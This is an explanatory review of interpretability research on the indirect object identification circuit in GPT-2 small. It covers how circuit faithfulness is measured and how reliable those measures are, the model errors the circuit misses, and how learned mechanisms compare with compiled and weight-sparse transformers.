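
Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, *completeness* and *minimality*. Let $M$ be the whole model and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when circuit $C$ runs with everything outside it ablated. The faithfulness score is the gap between the two:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

A lower score is better. Most later papers divide $F(C)$ by $F(M)$ instead, so that the ideal is 1, or 100%.

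A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of what the model uses. Suppose a model $M$ contains two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either of them works. Say the logit difference $F$ is 3 with either circuit or both, and 0 with neither. Then $F(C_1) = F(M) = 3$, and someone who had found only $C_1$ would think it was the whole mechanism.

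The completeness test exposes the mistake by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model. For every possible $K$ within the circuit, the *incompleteness score* should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If $C$ is $C_1$ and $K$ is all of $C_1$, removing $K$ leaves nothing of the circuit, so the circuit's logit difference is 0. The model still has $C_2$, so its logit difference is 3. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, the worst possible in this example.

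Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with heads that do nothing. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

In the OR example, the full circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$. Removing one head from $C_1$ on its own changes nothing, because $C_2$ still works. But if all of $C_2$ has already been removed ($K = C_2$), removing that head breaks the only circuit left, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.

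### How the IOI circuit scored

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score is 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which is where the 87% comes from.

Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and described all the resulting scores as small. Their other figures suggest that removing the three name movers is an exception. Without them, the model's logit difference falls by 5%, to about 3.4, while the circuit's falls to 2.11.

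The researchers then searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, and found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the normal logit difference. One of the sets contains two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2). They could not explain why these combinations matter. Self-repair by heads outside the circuit is one likely cause, since it would help the model but not the circuit.

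Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The effects of the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 were barely above 1%, and only after the team had removed all the name movers and negative heads.

The test is also weaker than it sounds because the formula ignores the direction of the change. To test name mover 9.6, the researchers first removed the other two name movers, which left the circuit with a logit difference of 1.91. Removing 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11. Head 9.6 passes because its removal changed the result, even though the circuit did slightly better without it.

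Wang and colleagues also built a *naive circuit* for comparison. It has 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. Its faithfulness score is 0.1, so it matches the model's average more closely than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads.

The negative name movers probably explain much of this. They lower the logit difference, and without them the full circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, well above the model's. The naive circuit omits these heads, but it also omits several heads that raise the logit difference, so the two omissions can cancel out. The completeness test partly reveals this. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit, the model did much better than what was left of the circuit. However, the targeted search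 found similarly bad cases for both the full and naive circuits.

All of these tests leave the MLPs running. Removing any one of the 11 MLPs after the first does little harm, but removing all of them reduces the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore achieve the 87% with every MLP in the model still running. Wang and colleagues left the study of the MLPs' contribution for later work.

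### The score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then retested the IOI circuit, varying one methodological choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
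| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts for the mean ablation | Higher |
| Use prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

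The first row casts some doubt on the original result. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions tests their claim most closely. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, because the circuit's errors of -1 and +0.9 nearly cancel. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found such cancellation between prompts in the real circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude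 that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

A newer evaluation shows how large the effect of the ablation can be. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads at 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation. These scores are not directly comparable with Wang's 87%, because they measure progress from an *empty circuit*, in which all the heads are ablated:

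$$\text{score} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

The averages also come from different sets of prompts. Zhang's group used 128 ABC prompts per template, while Wang's used about seven. Miller's results suggest that this difference alone would raise the score.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task, so no single ablation gives the true score. Their examples are tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so their workings are known. One of these models calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every text, so resample ablation leaves that information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the information, which makes the connection look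 essential. Three automated search methods had appeared to make mistakes on such models, but all three found the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues judged them by the kind of ablation they had used in the search.

For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend mean ablation to study how the model chooses between two names, and zero ablation to also study how it predicts that a name comes next.

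### GPT-2's own mistakes

If a circuit explains how a model chooses a name, it should also choose the wrong name when the model does. To test this, Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts by whether GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, then measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model.

| Circuit | Ablation | Score | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
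|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang's 26 heads | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution patching, 6,498 connections | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Under mean ablation, Wang's circuit gives the right name in about 85% of the cases where the model gets it wrong. The automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's whole output, an objective that doesn't specifically favour right answers, but the circuits they found still failed to reproduce most of the model's errors.

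The apparent improvement in the second row arises mostly because the circuit makes more mistakes of every kind under resample ablation. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing the model's errors with correct answers that were equally close calls. Under resample ablation, the circuit chose the wrong name in 40% of the cases where the model did, and in 29% of the matched cases where the model was right. Under mean ablation, the figures were 15% and 5%. In both settings, the circuit has only a weak tendency to make mistakes on the same prompts as the model.

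Average agreement can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because errors are rare. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one test set. An imaginary circuit that always gives the right name would agree with the model on the other 25,775, or 99.1%, while reproducing none of its errors. Wang's circuit agreed with the model on 99.34% of its right answers and 14.22% of its errors, or 98.6% overall, so the imaginary circuit would be the better explanation by this measure.

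The average logit difference is no more sensitive. If the model favoured the wrong name by 1 on each of the 225 prompts while the circuit favoured the right name by 1, their averages would differ by less than 0.02. The average is normally about 3.5.

### What the circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads that would restore the missing errors. They considered 3,574 possible additions to Wang's circuit, each a single head at one kind of position. They used gradients to find promising candidates, tested these by adding them to the circuit, and penalised any extension that was too large or made too many right answers wrong.

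The final extension makes 63 additions to the circuit, more than tripling its size. On the 26,000 prompts, which the search had not used, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, but its agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. It matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. The overall figure alone would therefore show almost none of the improvement on errors.

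Two comparisons show that the extension does more than make the circuit less accurate. Random extensions of a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Raising the repeated name's logit by a fixed amount, until the circuit lost as many right answers as it did with the extension, reproduced only 20%. The main test may understate the loss of right answers, though, because the loss doubled to 0.85 percentage points on another 5,200 prompts.

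The researchers traced the 137 recovered errors to two computations that Wang's circuit omits. Both change how the existing heads behave instead of supplying a separate route to the answer.

One involves the object in the sentence. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly gives "Courtney" a higher probability than "Sara". Some of the added heads carry information about "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads then send the name movers a different signal, so the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only this altered signal into Wang's circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

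To check that the object was responsible, they replaced what the added heads read from it with information from a version of the prompt about a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, although the experiment doesn't show which property of a bone causes the errors.

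The other omitted computation happens at the position of the right name. Five heads in the first layer, including the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10, write to that position, and later MLPs process the result. This changes the keys that the name movers match against, so the ordinary name movers attend less to the right name and the negative name movers attend more to it. Both changes favour the wrong name. Inserting only the altered keys into Wang's circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while altering the keys at other positions reproduced none.

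Wang and colleagues traced the name movers' queries but not their keys. This was a sensible way to find the most important heads, but it missed one cause of the model's mistakes.

### 99.3% or 79.7%?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 2026 audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts right, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The audit nevertheless describes its result as within the range Wang and colleagues found.

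The two studies define success differently. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence, and count a success only if the first word it writes is the right name. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 35%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%. This would be a success by Wang's measure but a failure in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit. Such cases could be common, since the mean probability of the right name in Wang's prompts was only 49%.

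The model's accuracy also varied with the prompt. The audit used eight phrases for the object, one of which was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase but on only 19 of the other 255, so its accuracy on those was 92.5%. In four further samples, it failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys. A plausible reason is that "the" often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the car", so the model may have predicted "the" instead of the name. The audit doesn't report what the model predicted in these cases, so this is a guess.

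Zhang's group compared only the two names, as Wang's did, and found an error rate of 0.9% over 100,000 prompts, which supports the 99.3% figure. The audit's failures are probably mostly cases where the model didn't write a name at all, which the IOI circuit wasn't meant to explain.

The audit also shows that a feature can predict a model's failure without causing it. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was the strongest predictor of failure, but when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it, accuracy on the prompts about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

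### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to design prompts that should cause the model to make mistakes. If the model rules out the name that occurs twice, it should perform worse when both names occur twice. They therefore inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the usual prompt. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead, which left "Mary" as the only name that occurred once.

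| Extra sentence | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| About John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that adding a sentence is not enough by itself to harm performance, which supports the idea that the model relies on repetition. But that idea is incomplete, because a model that only eliminated repeated names would favour neither name here. GPT-2 small still chose the right one in more than three-quarters of cases.

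In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. In their DoubleIO prompts, both names occur twice before the answer. In their TripleIO prompts, the correct name occurs three times and the wrong one twice, so a procedure that rules out the most frequent name should fail.

| Prompts | Logit difference of the circuit | Logit difference of the model | Circuit as a share of the model |
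|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.12 | 3.48 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 259% |

The circuit did far better than its supposed algorithm allows, and better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers test circuits. In Wang's circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads are active only at S2, the second "John", and the test replaces their output at every other position with an average. When "Mary" occurs again, the heads that would detect the repetition are therefore switched off at that position, so the circuit can detect only the repetition of "John", which is always the name to avoid.

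The researchers call this *S2 hacking*. It is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6, which divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the whole model but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit. The whole model has to compute which repetition matters, while the design of the test gives the circuit that information.

Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. The new circuits contained all the heads of the original and added only connections from the extra words, so 92% of the connections overlapped for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a description of which heads the model uses. But the three-step algorithm (list the names, remove the repeated ones, give the one that remains) doesn't generalise, because it can't explain how the model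 chooses between two repeated names.

### Can patching a direction mislead?

In S2 hacking, the intervention supplies information that the model would otherwise have had to work out. A related problem can arise in *subspace patching*, which copies only the value along one direction from one prompt to another. Makelov and colleagues found this problem with a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs.

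An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the order of the names, but no later component uses it. Later components use only the second, which is always 0. The output is then (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on its partner. Copying the whole output from the partner has no effect on later components, because the second number is still 0.

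Suppose a researcher copies only the value along the diagonal, which is determined by the sum of the two numbers. The sum changes from 1 to −1 while the difference stays at 1, so the pair becomes (0, −1). The second number is never −1 in normal use, but later components respond to it. So the diagonal direction controls the answer even though the model doesn't use it to find the answer.

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues object that this definition is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and want to keep. They attribute the illusions that Makelov's group found in practice to how the group trained and evaluated its directions.

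The two sides can agree on the arithmetic of the example but disagree about when to reject an explanation. For IOI, this disagreement affects some results more than others. When Makelov's group removed the part of the MLP direction that later components can't read, most of the direction's effect disappeared. The direction for the name's position at the end of the sentence kept nearly all of its effect after the same check, so the evidence for that signal doesn't depend on which side is right.

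### Would different prompts give a different circuit?

Automated searches can also return a different circuit when researchers change a few of the prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to guarantee that this won't happen. They randomly delete some of the prompts, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the connections that the search includes in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each prompt, the resulting circuit stays the same after up to $r$ changes to the original set of prompts, where

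$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

A change means adding, deleting or replacing one prompt, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one change. Deleting 99% of the prompts in each run would extend the guarantee to 59 changes, but would leave very few prompts for the search unless the original set is large.

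On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method found a circuit with 12.9% of the model's connections that always gave the right answer. The ordinary search, a form of edge attribution patching, needed 30% to do the same. Anani and colleagues tuned the method separately for each language task and reported the best setting, so the difference may be somewhat smaller in practice. They also tested only circuits from the automated search, so the guarantee doesn't cover the 26 heads that Wang's group found by hand.

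A stable circuit may not be faithful, because a search can make the same mistake on every sample of prompts. Anani and colleagues also measure how often a circuit gives the right answer rather than how often it matches the model. On a harder version of IOI, with prompts unlike those used in the search, the model was right 79% of the time and the certified circuit 91%. They count this as an advantage of the circuit, but it means that on at least 12% of all the prompts, the circuit must have been right where the model was wrong. Like Wang's circuit, it doesn't explain those mistakes.

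## How does the learned mechanism differ from one an engineer would design?

An engineer could solve the IOI task with a three-line program:

```
names = every name in the prompt      # Mary, John, John
once  = names that occur only once    # Mary
print(once)
```

Wang and colleagues describe GPT-2 small's method in nearly the same three steps, but the circuit they found has 26 heads, and the model doesn't follow the steps exactly.

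An engineer could implement succession in two obvious ways. One is a lookup table that stores each item with its successor, so that "Monday" returns "Tuesday". The other is a program that stores each sequence as a list, finds the item's index, adds one, and returns the item at the new index. With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, that is `days[(index + 1) % 7]`, where taking the remainder after division by 7 makes Monday follow Sunday. The lookup table only covers items that someone has entered, while the list program works for any list it is given.

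### The fewest heads that could answer "Mary"

A transformer can't run these programs as written, so a fair comparison requires translating them into attention heads. The second line of the IOI program is hard to translate because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. At the first "John", it has no information about the second, so it can't mark the first as repeated. It can only detect the repetition at the second "John" and then pass that information on.

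A literal translation therefore needs three heads in successive layers. At the second "John", one head finds the earlier "John" and records its position. A second head carries that record to the end of the sentence, where a third copies a name from any other position.

If the word order is fixed, two heads in a single layer are enough. Suppose both act at the end of the sentence. Head A attends equally to the first two names and adds 10 times its attention to each name's logit. Head B attends only to the latest name and subtracts 10 times its attention from that name's logit.

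| | "Mary" | "John" | Any other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The result is the same for "John and Mary". This design takes the names in the first clause and removes the most recent name, without checking which name occurs twice.

A single head can't do the task in one layer if it treats all names alike. Suppose it raises the scores of the names it attends to. To predict "Mary", it has to attend more to the first name than to the other two combined in "Mary and John … John", but more to the second name than to the other two combined in "John and Mary … John". No fixed set of attention weights can do both. If the head instead lowers the scores of the names it attends to, it can put "Mary" above "John", but both end up below every name that isn't in the prompt.

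### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. An *elementwise* instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A *select-aggregate* instruction chooses which positions each position reads from and averages their values, as an attention head does. For example, a position that selects two others holding 10 and 20 receives 15.

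A RASP program gives only an upper bound on the number of heads and layers a task needs, because someone may find a program that uses fewer, as the two-head design for IOI illustrates.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformer weights. The compiler builds an MLP or attention head for each instruction, arranges these in layers, and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. One example program calculates the proportion of x's in the text so far. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. The other two hold the program's variables: whether the current character is an x, and the proportion so far. One MLP and one attention head compute both variables.

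Tracr would compile succession into a different mechanism from the one in Pythia-1.4B. Incrementing "Monday" needs no information from other positions, so it is an elementwise instruction, which Tracr turns into an MLP that works as a lookup table. A separate attention head would then move the result to the end of the text. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 does both steps, since its OV matrix moves the token and increments it.

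Tracr would also give each of the 294 items in Gould's test its own direction. GPT-2 small has a successor head too, but each of its heads reads from the residual stream through only 64 dimensions, which is too few to keep 294 items in separate directions. Shared features, such as the last digit, therefore reduce the number of dimensions needed as well as the amount the model has to learn.

But according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and much wider residual streams than trained models, and their attention is all-or-nothing.

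To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed them by training one matrix that maps the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. For the program that calculates the proportion of x's, 6 dimensions worked as well as the original 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the matrix discarded the inputs that the task doesn't need and let some of the remaining variables overlap. Having too few dimensions is therefore enough to make variables share directions, even in a model with only one task.

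*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that Daniel Friedman and colleagues constrained a transformer during training so that they could then convert it into readable code.

### Training a model to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) combined design with training in *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Researchers can use them to test whether their methods find the right circuit. Eighty-five started as Tracr programs. The other has a simplified version of the IOI circuit, with the three steps of the literal translation: detecting the duplicate, carrying its position to the end, and raising the logits of all names except the repeated one.

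The IOI model has six layers with four heads each, and each step of the design corresponds to a whole layer. With 24 heads in total, it is smaller than GPT-2 small but has more than the three heads the task needs.

The training method uses pairs of inputs. Researchers replace one variable in the designed circuit with its value on the second input, and make the same replacement in the matching part of the transformer. They then train the transformer to change its answer in the same way as the design. In the IOI design, for example, changing the recorded position should change which name the model avoids.

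This was not enough to produce the intended circuit, because although the matching parts behaved correctly, other parts of the transformer also affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore penalized any change in the output when they replaced the values of parts outside the design. For 16 of the models based on Tracr programs, they trained until no such replacement changed the answer on the validation data.

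Even so, some of those outside parts did affect the answer when the researchers set their outputs to zero, a method called zero ablation. Training had only made the models insensitive to changes between normal values, and zero may not be one of those. The researchers say this could mean the circuits are not entirely correct, although many in the field consider zero ablation unreliable.

### A two-head solution

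Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models without MLPs or layer normalisation only on IOI. The vocabulary consisted of six names and two special tokens. Each prompt contained three names in a row, as in "John Mary John", and the model had to output the name that occurred only once.

| Model | Result |
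|---|---|
| No attention heads | Each of the six names gets about 16.7% |
| One layer, one head | Each of the two names in the prompt gets about 50% |
| One layer, two heads | 100% accuracy |
| One layer, two heads, no position information | About 70% accuracy |

The two-head solution resembles the design with heads A and B. The output of one head points roughly towards the sum of the two names, and that of the other towards the right name minus the wrong one. Together they leave only the right name:

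$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}$$

The split is not perfect, since the second head also writes partly in the direction of the sum.

Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the latest name and to the name that isn't repeated. But in a model with one layer, a name's attention score depends only on which name it is and its position, so it can't depend on whether the name is repeated. If all six names had the same scores, the head's attention pattern would be the same for both word orders. The reported difference therefore implies that the head scores some names differently from others, which the averages over all names hide.

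There are only 60 possible prompts, and the model saw all of them in every training step, so we can't tell from its perfect score whether it learned a rule for any two names or a solution that happens to work for these six names.

Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, which works more like GPT-2 small. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93 percentage points, and removing it from the keys by about 27. The second head's attention therefore depends on the first head's output, as the name movers' attention depends on the output of the S-inhibition heads.

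### Transformers with few connections

The models described so far are tiny or do a single task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models to predict the next token in Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

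The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary (*dense*) model that was about equally good at predicting code. On average, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel that an attention head or MLP uses to read or write. The first layer's MLP detects that a token opens a string, and separately whether it uses a single or double quotation mark. A head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the final position, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark. A successor head uses the same path, from the first MLP through one attention head to the output, and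 also promotes a token related to the one it attends to, though in the quotation mark circuit the researchers could list every connection.

The 12 nodes can't be compared directly with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 query channels, 64 key channels and 64 value channels, so the circuit has 4,992 channels. Some of these may be unnecessary for IOI, but Wang's group didn't try to remove them. None of the 20 Python tasks is a version of IOI, so nobody knows how small an IOI circuit would be in a sparse model.

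These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed number of parameters, sparser models predict less well. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined whether single weights have recognisable functions. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models did, far more than in the dense comparison model, Pythia-70m.

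### Designed and learned mechanisms compared

| Trait | Designed version | IOI in GPT-2 small | Successor head 12.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Two or three heads for IOI; a table or an addition for succession | 26 heads, plus MLPs | One head and the first MLP |
| Redundancy | None | Several heads for each step, with backups | One head scores far above the rest |
| Opposing parts | Only where subtraction is part of the method | Two heads lower the right name | None identified |
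| Functions per part | One | Some heads have other jobs elsewhere | Succession, acronyms and copying |
| Rule | Exact | A preference that varies by prompt | Biased towards later items |
| Outside the test prompts | Follows from the program | Partly fails when both names repeat | Many successor heads also increment Roman numerals |

The designed version isn't always better on the last row. A lookup table without Roman numerals could not increment "IV", while many successor heads can, because they learned from far more text than the eight sequences in the test.

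### Is the task just a small part of what the model learned?

GPT-2 small learned to predict web text, and IOI sentences are a tiny part of it. Heads that look redundant on these sentences may behave differently from each other on other sentences. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues suggest that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only a slice of the training data.

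Adhikari similarly suggests, based on the two-head model, that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models have many tasks to learn. The result fits this explanation, but other differences from GPT-2 small could also explain it, since the two-head model has a fixed word order, six names instead of thousands, and no MLPs. A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same IOI sentences, add a wide range of other text to one copy's training data, and compare the circuits.

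The sparse models learned from a broad range of Python code and still developed compact circuits, so training on many tasks does not by itself make circuits large. But the main parts of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The remaining 32 presumably serve other purposes. Training on many tasks may therefore better explain why one part has several functions than why one task needs so many parts.

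### Does training reward tidy parts?

An engineer tries to keep parts few and separate because people have to understand and repair the program. Ordinary training only rewards better predictions. If a model predicts the next word equally well whether one head does a job or four heads share it, training does not favour the single head.

The sparse models provide the best evidence for this explanation, because comparing them with a dense model comes closest to changing only the relevant condition. The dense model predicts code about equally well, but its training did not limit the number of connections, and its circuits are about 16 times larger. *InterpBench* provides similar evidence about separation. It trained each model to imitate a designed circuit for one task, but parts of the model outside that circuit still affected the answer until training penalised their influence.

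Training rewards some forms of economy. A dense model has a limited number of dimensions, so it can represent more by using them for several purposes at once. The compressed Tracr model did this for one small program. A mechanism that looks untidy to an engineer, who counts parts and connections, may therefore be using its dimensions efficiently.

This explanation doesn't account for all of the disorder. Even in the sparse models, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. They suggest that a little sharing of nodes may be useful to the model, or that wider models would not need it.

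### Do the opposing heads improve calibration?

An engineer would not add a part that lowers the score of the right answer, but heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small do this. One proposed reason is that they keep the model from being overconfident on text in general.

In the two-head model, subtraction is part of the calculation, which suggests another reason for a model to have parts that push in opposite directions. The second head lowers the wrong name's score, even though the task has only one right answer and the model gains nothing from caution. Subtraction could play the same role in GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, where heads that suppress copied tokens help with IOI by lowering the wrong name's score.

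This explanation doesn't account for GPT-2 small, where the opposing heads lower the correct name. Any benefit from them has to come from other text, as both the calibration theory and copy suppression assume. Researchers can't test either theory on the small models, which are never given other text. The 20 tasks for the sparse models can't settle the question either, because each offers a choice between two completions, and the researchers selected circuits for their performance on that choice. To find out, someone would have to train a model without such heads and check whether its confidence becomes less accurate.

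### Is the head the wrong unit?

Some of the disorder may come from describing the model in terms of whole heads. A head that contains two separate mechanisms appears to have two functions, and four heads that share one mechanism appear redundant. Earlier results partly support this explanation. In most S-inhibition heads, one or two of 64 parts account for much of the head's influence on where name mover 9.9 attends.

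A discussion of the forum post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small model whose task could be done perfectly by a copying head and a negative copying head. Researchers at Anthropic had instead concluded that the model was squeezing more mechanisms into its heads than would normally fit. One commenter concludes that an apparently messy model may just be running an algorithm that the researchers haven't understood.

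The sparse models show that smaller units can make a circuit readable, but those models are also simpler, so a better description isn't the only reason for the improvement. The comparison of circuit sizes used the same small units for both models, and the dense circuits were much larger, which suggests that the dense models are more tangled. However, those units were individual neurons and channels. One meaningful direction in a dense model can combine many of them, so a count of directions might be much lower.

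Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its internal states and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect. If bridges worked reliably, they would show that the dense model contains a tidy mechanism in a form that is hard to see, but two examples, which the researchers call preliminary, can't establish that.

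Some irregularities may have no purpose. Commenting on Buck Shlegeris's 2023 forum post *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, a researcher who worked on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* distinguishes mechanisms that are "deliberate or useful" from "bugs or quirks". Head 12.0's preference for later items could be either. It helps when a text skips ahead in a sequence, but it also raises the logits of later items when the next one is correct.

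The four explanations are compatible. The explanation that training doesn't reward tidiness has the most direct evidence, because researchers changed the training and the circuits became smaller. The small models show at most that the other three are possible.

### When does a model run the program that fits it?

The three-line program gives the right answer to every ordinary IOI prompt, and GPT-2 small nearly always does too. That isn't enough to conclude that the model runs the program, because other procedures give the same answers. One alternative is to drop only the most recent name, as the two-head design does. The prompts that Wang and colleagues designed to confuse the model can distinguish these procedures:

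| | Ordinary prompt | Extra sentence about John | Extra sentence about Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every repeated name | Mary | Mary | No name left |
| Drop the most recent name | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| GPT-2 small | Mary in 99.3% of cases | Mary in 99.6% | Mary in 76.6% |

Neither procedure matches the last column, because the first gives no reason to prefer Mary and the second makes no mistakes. GPT-2 small may use a mixture of the two or something else.

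The problem remains even in models trained for a single task. Weiss's group compared the attention patterns in their RASP programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the match varied and was only partial for reversing a sequence.

The Tracr compression experiments show that a model can depart from a program even when researchers train it to stay close. One program sorts numbers by calculating each number's correct position and then moving it there. Training penalised the compressed model for wrong answers and for any difference from the original model in each layer's output. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs stayed at about 0.8. It seems to store the position as a single number, whereas the original model has a separate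 direction for each possible position.

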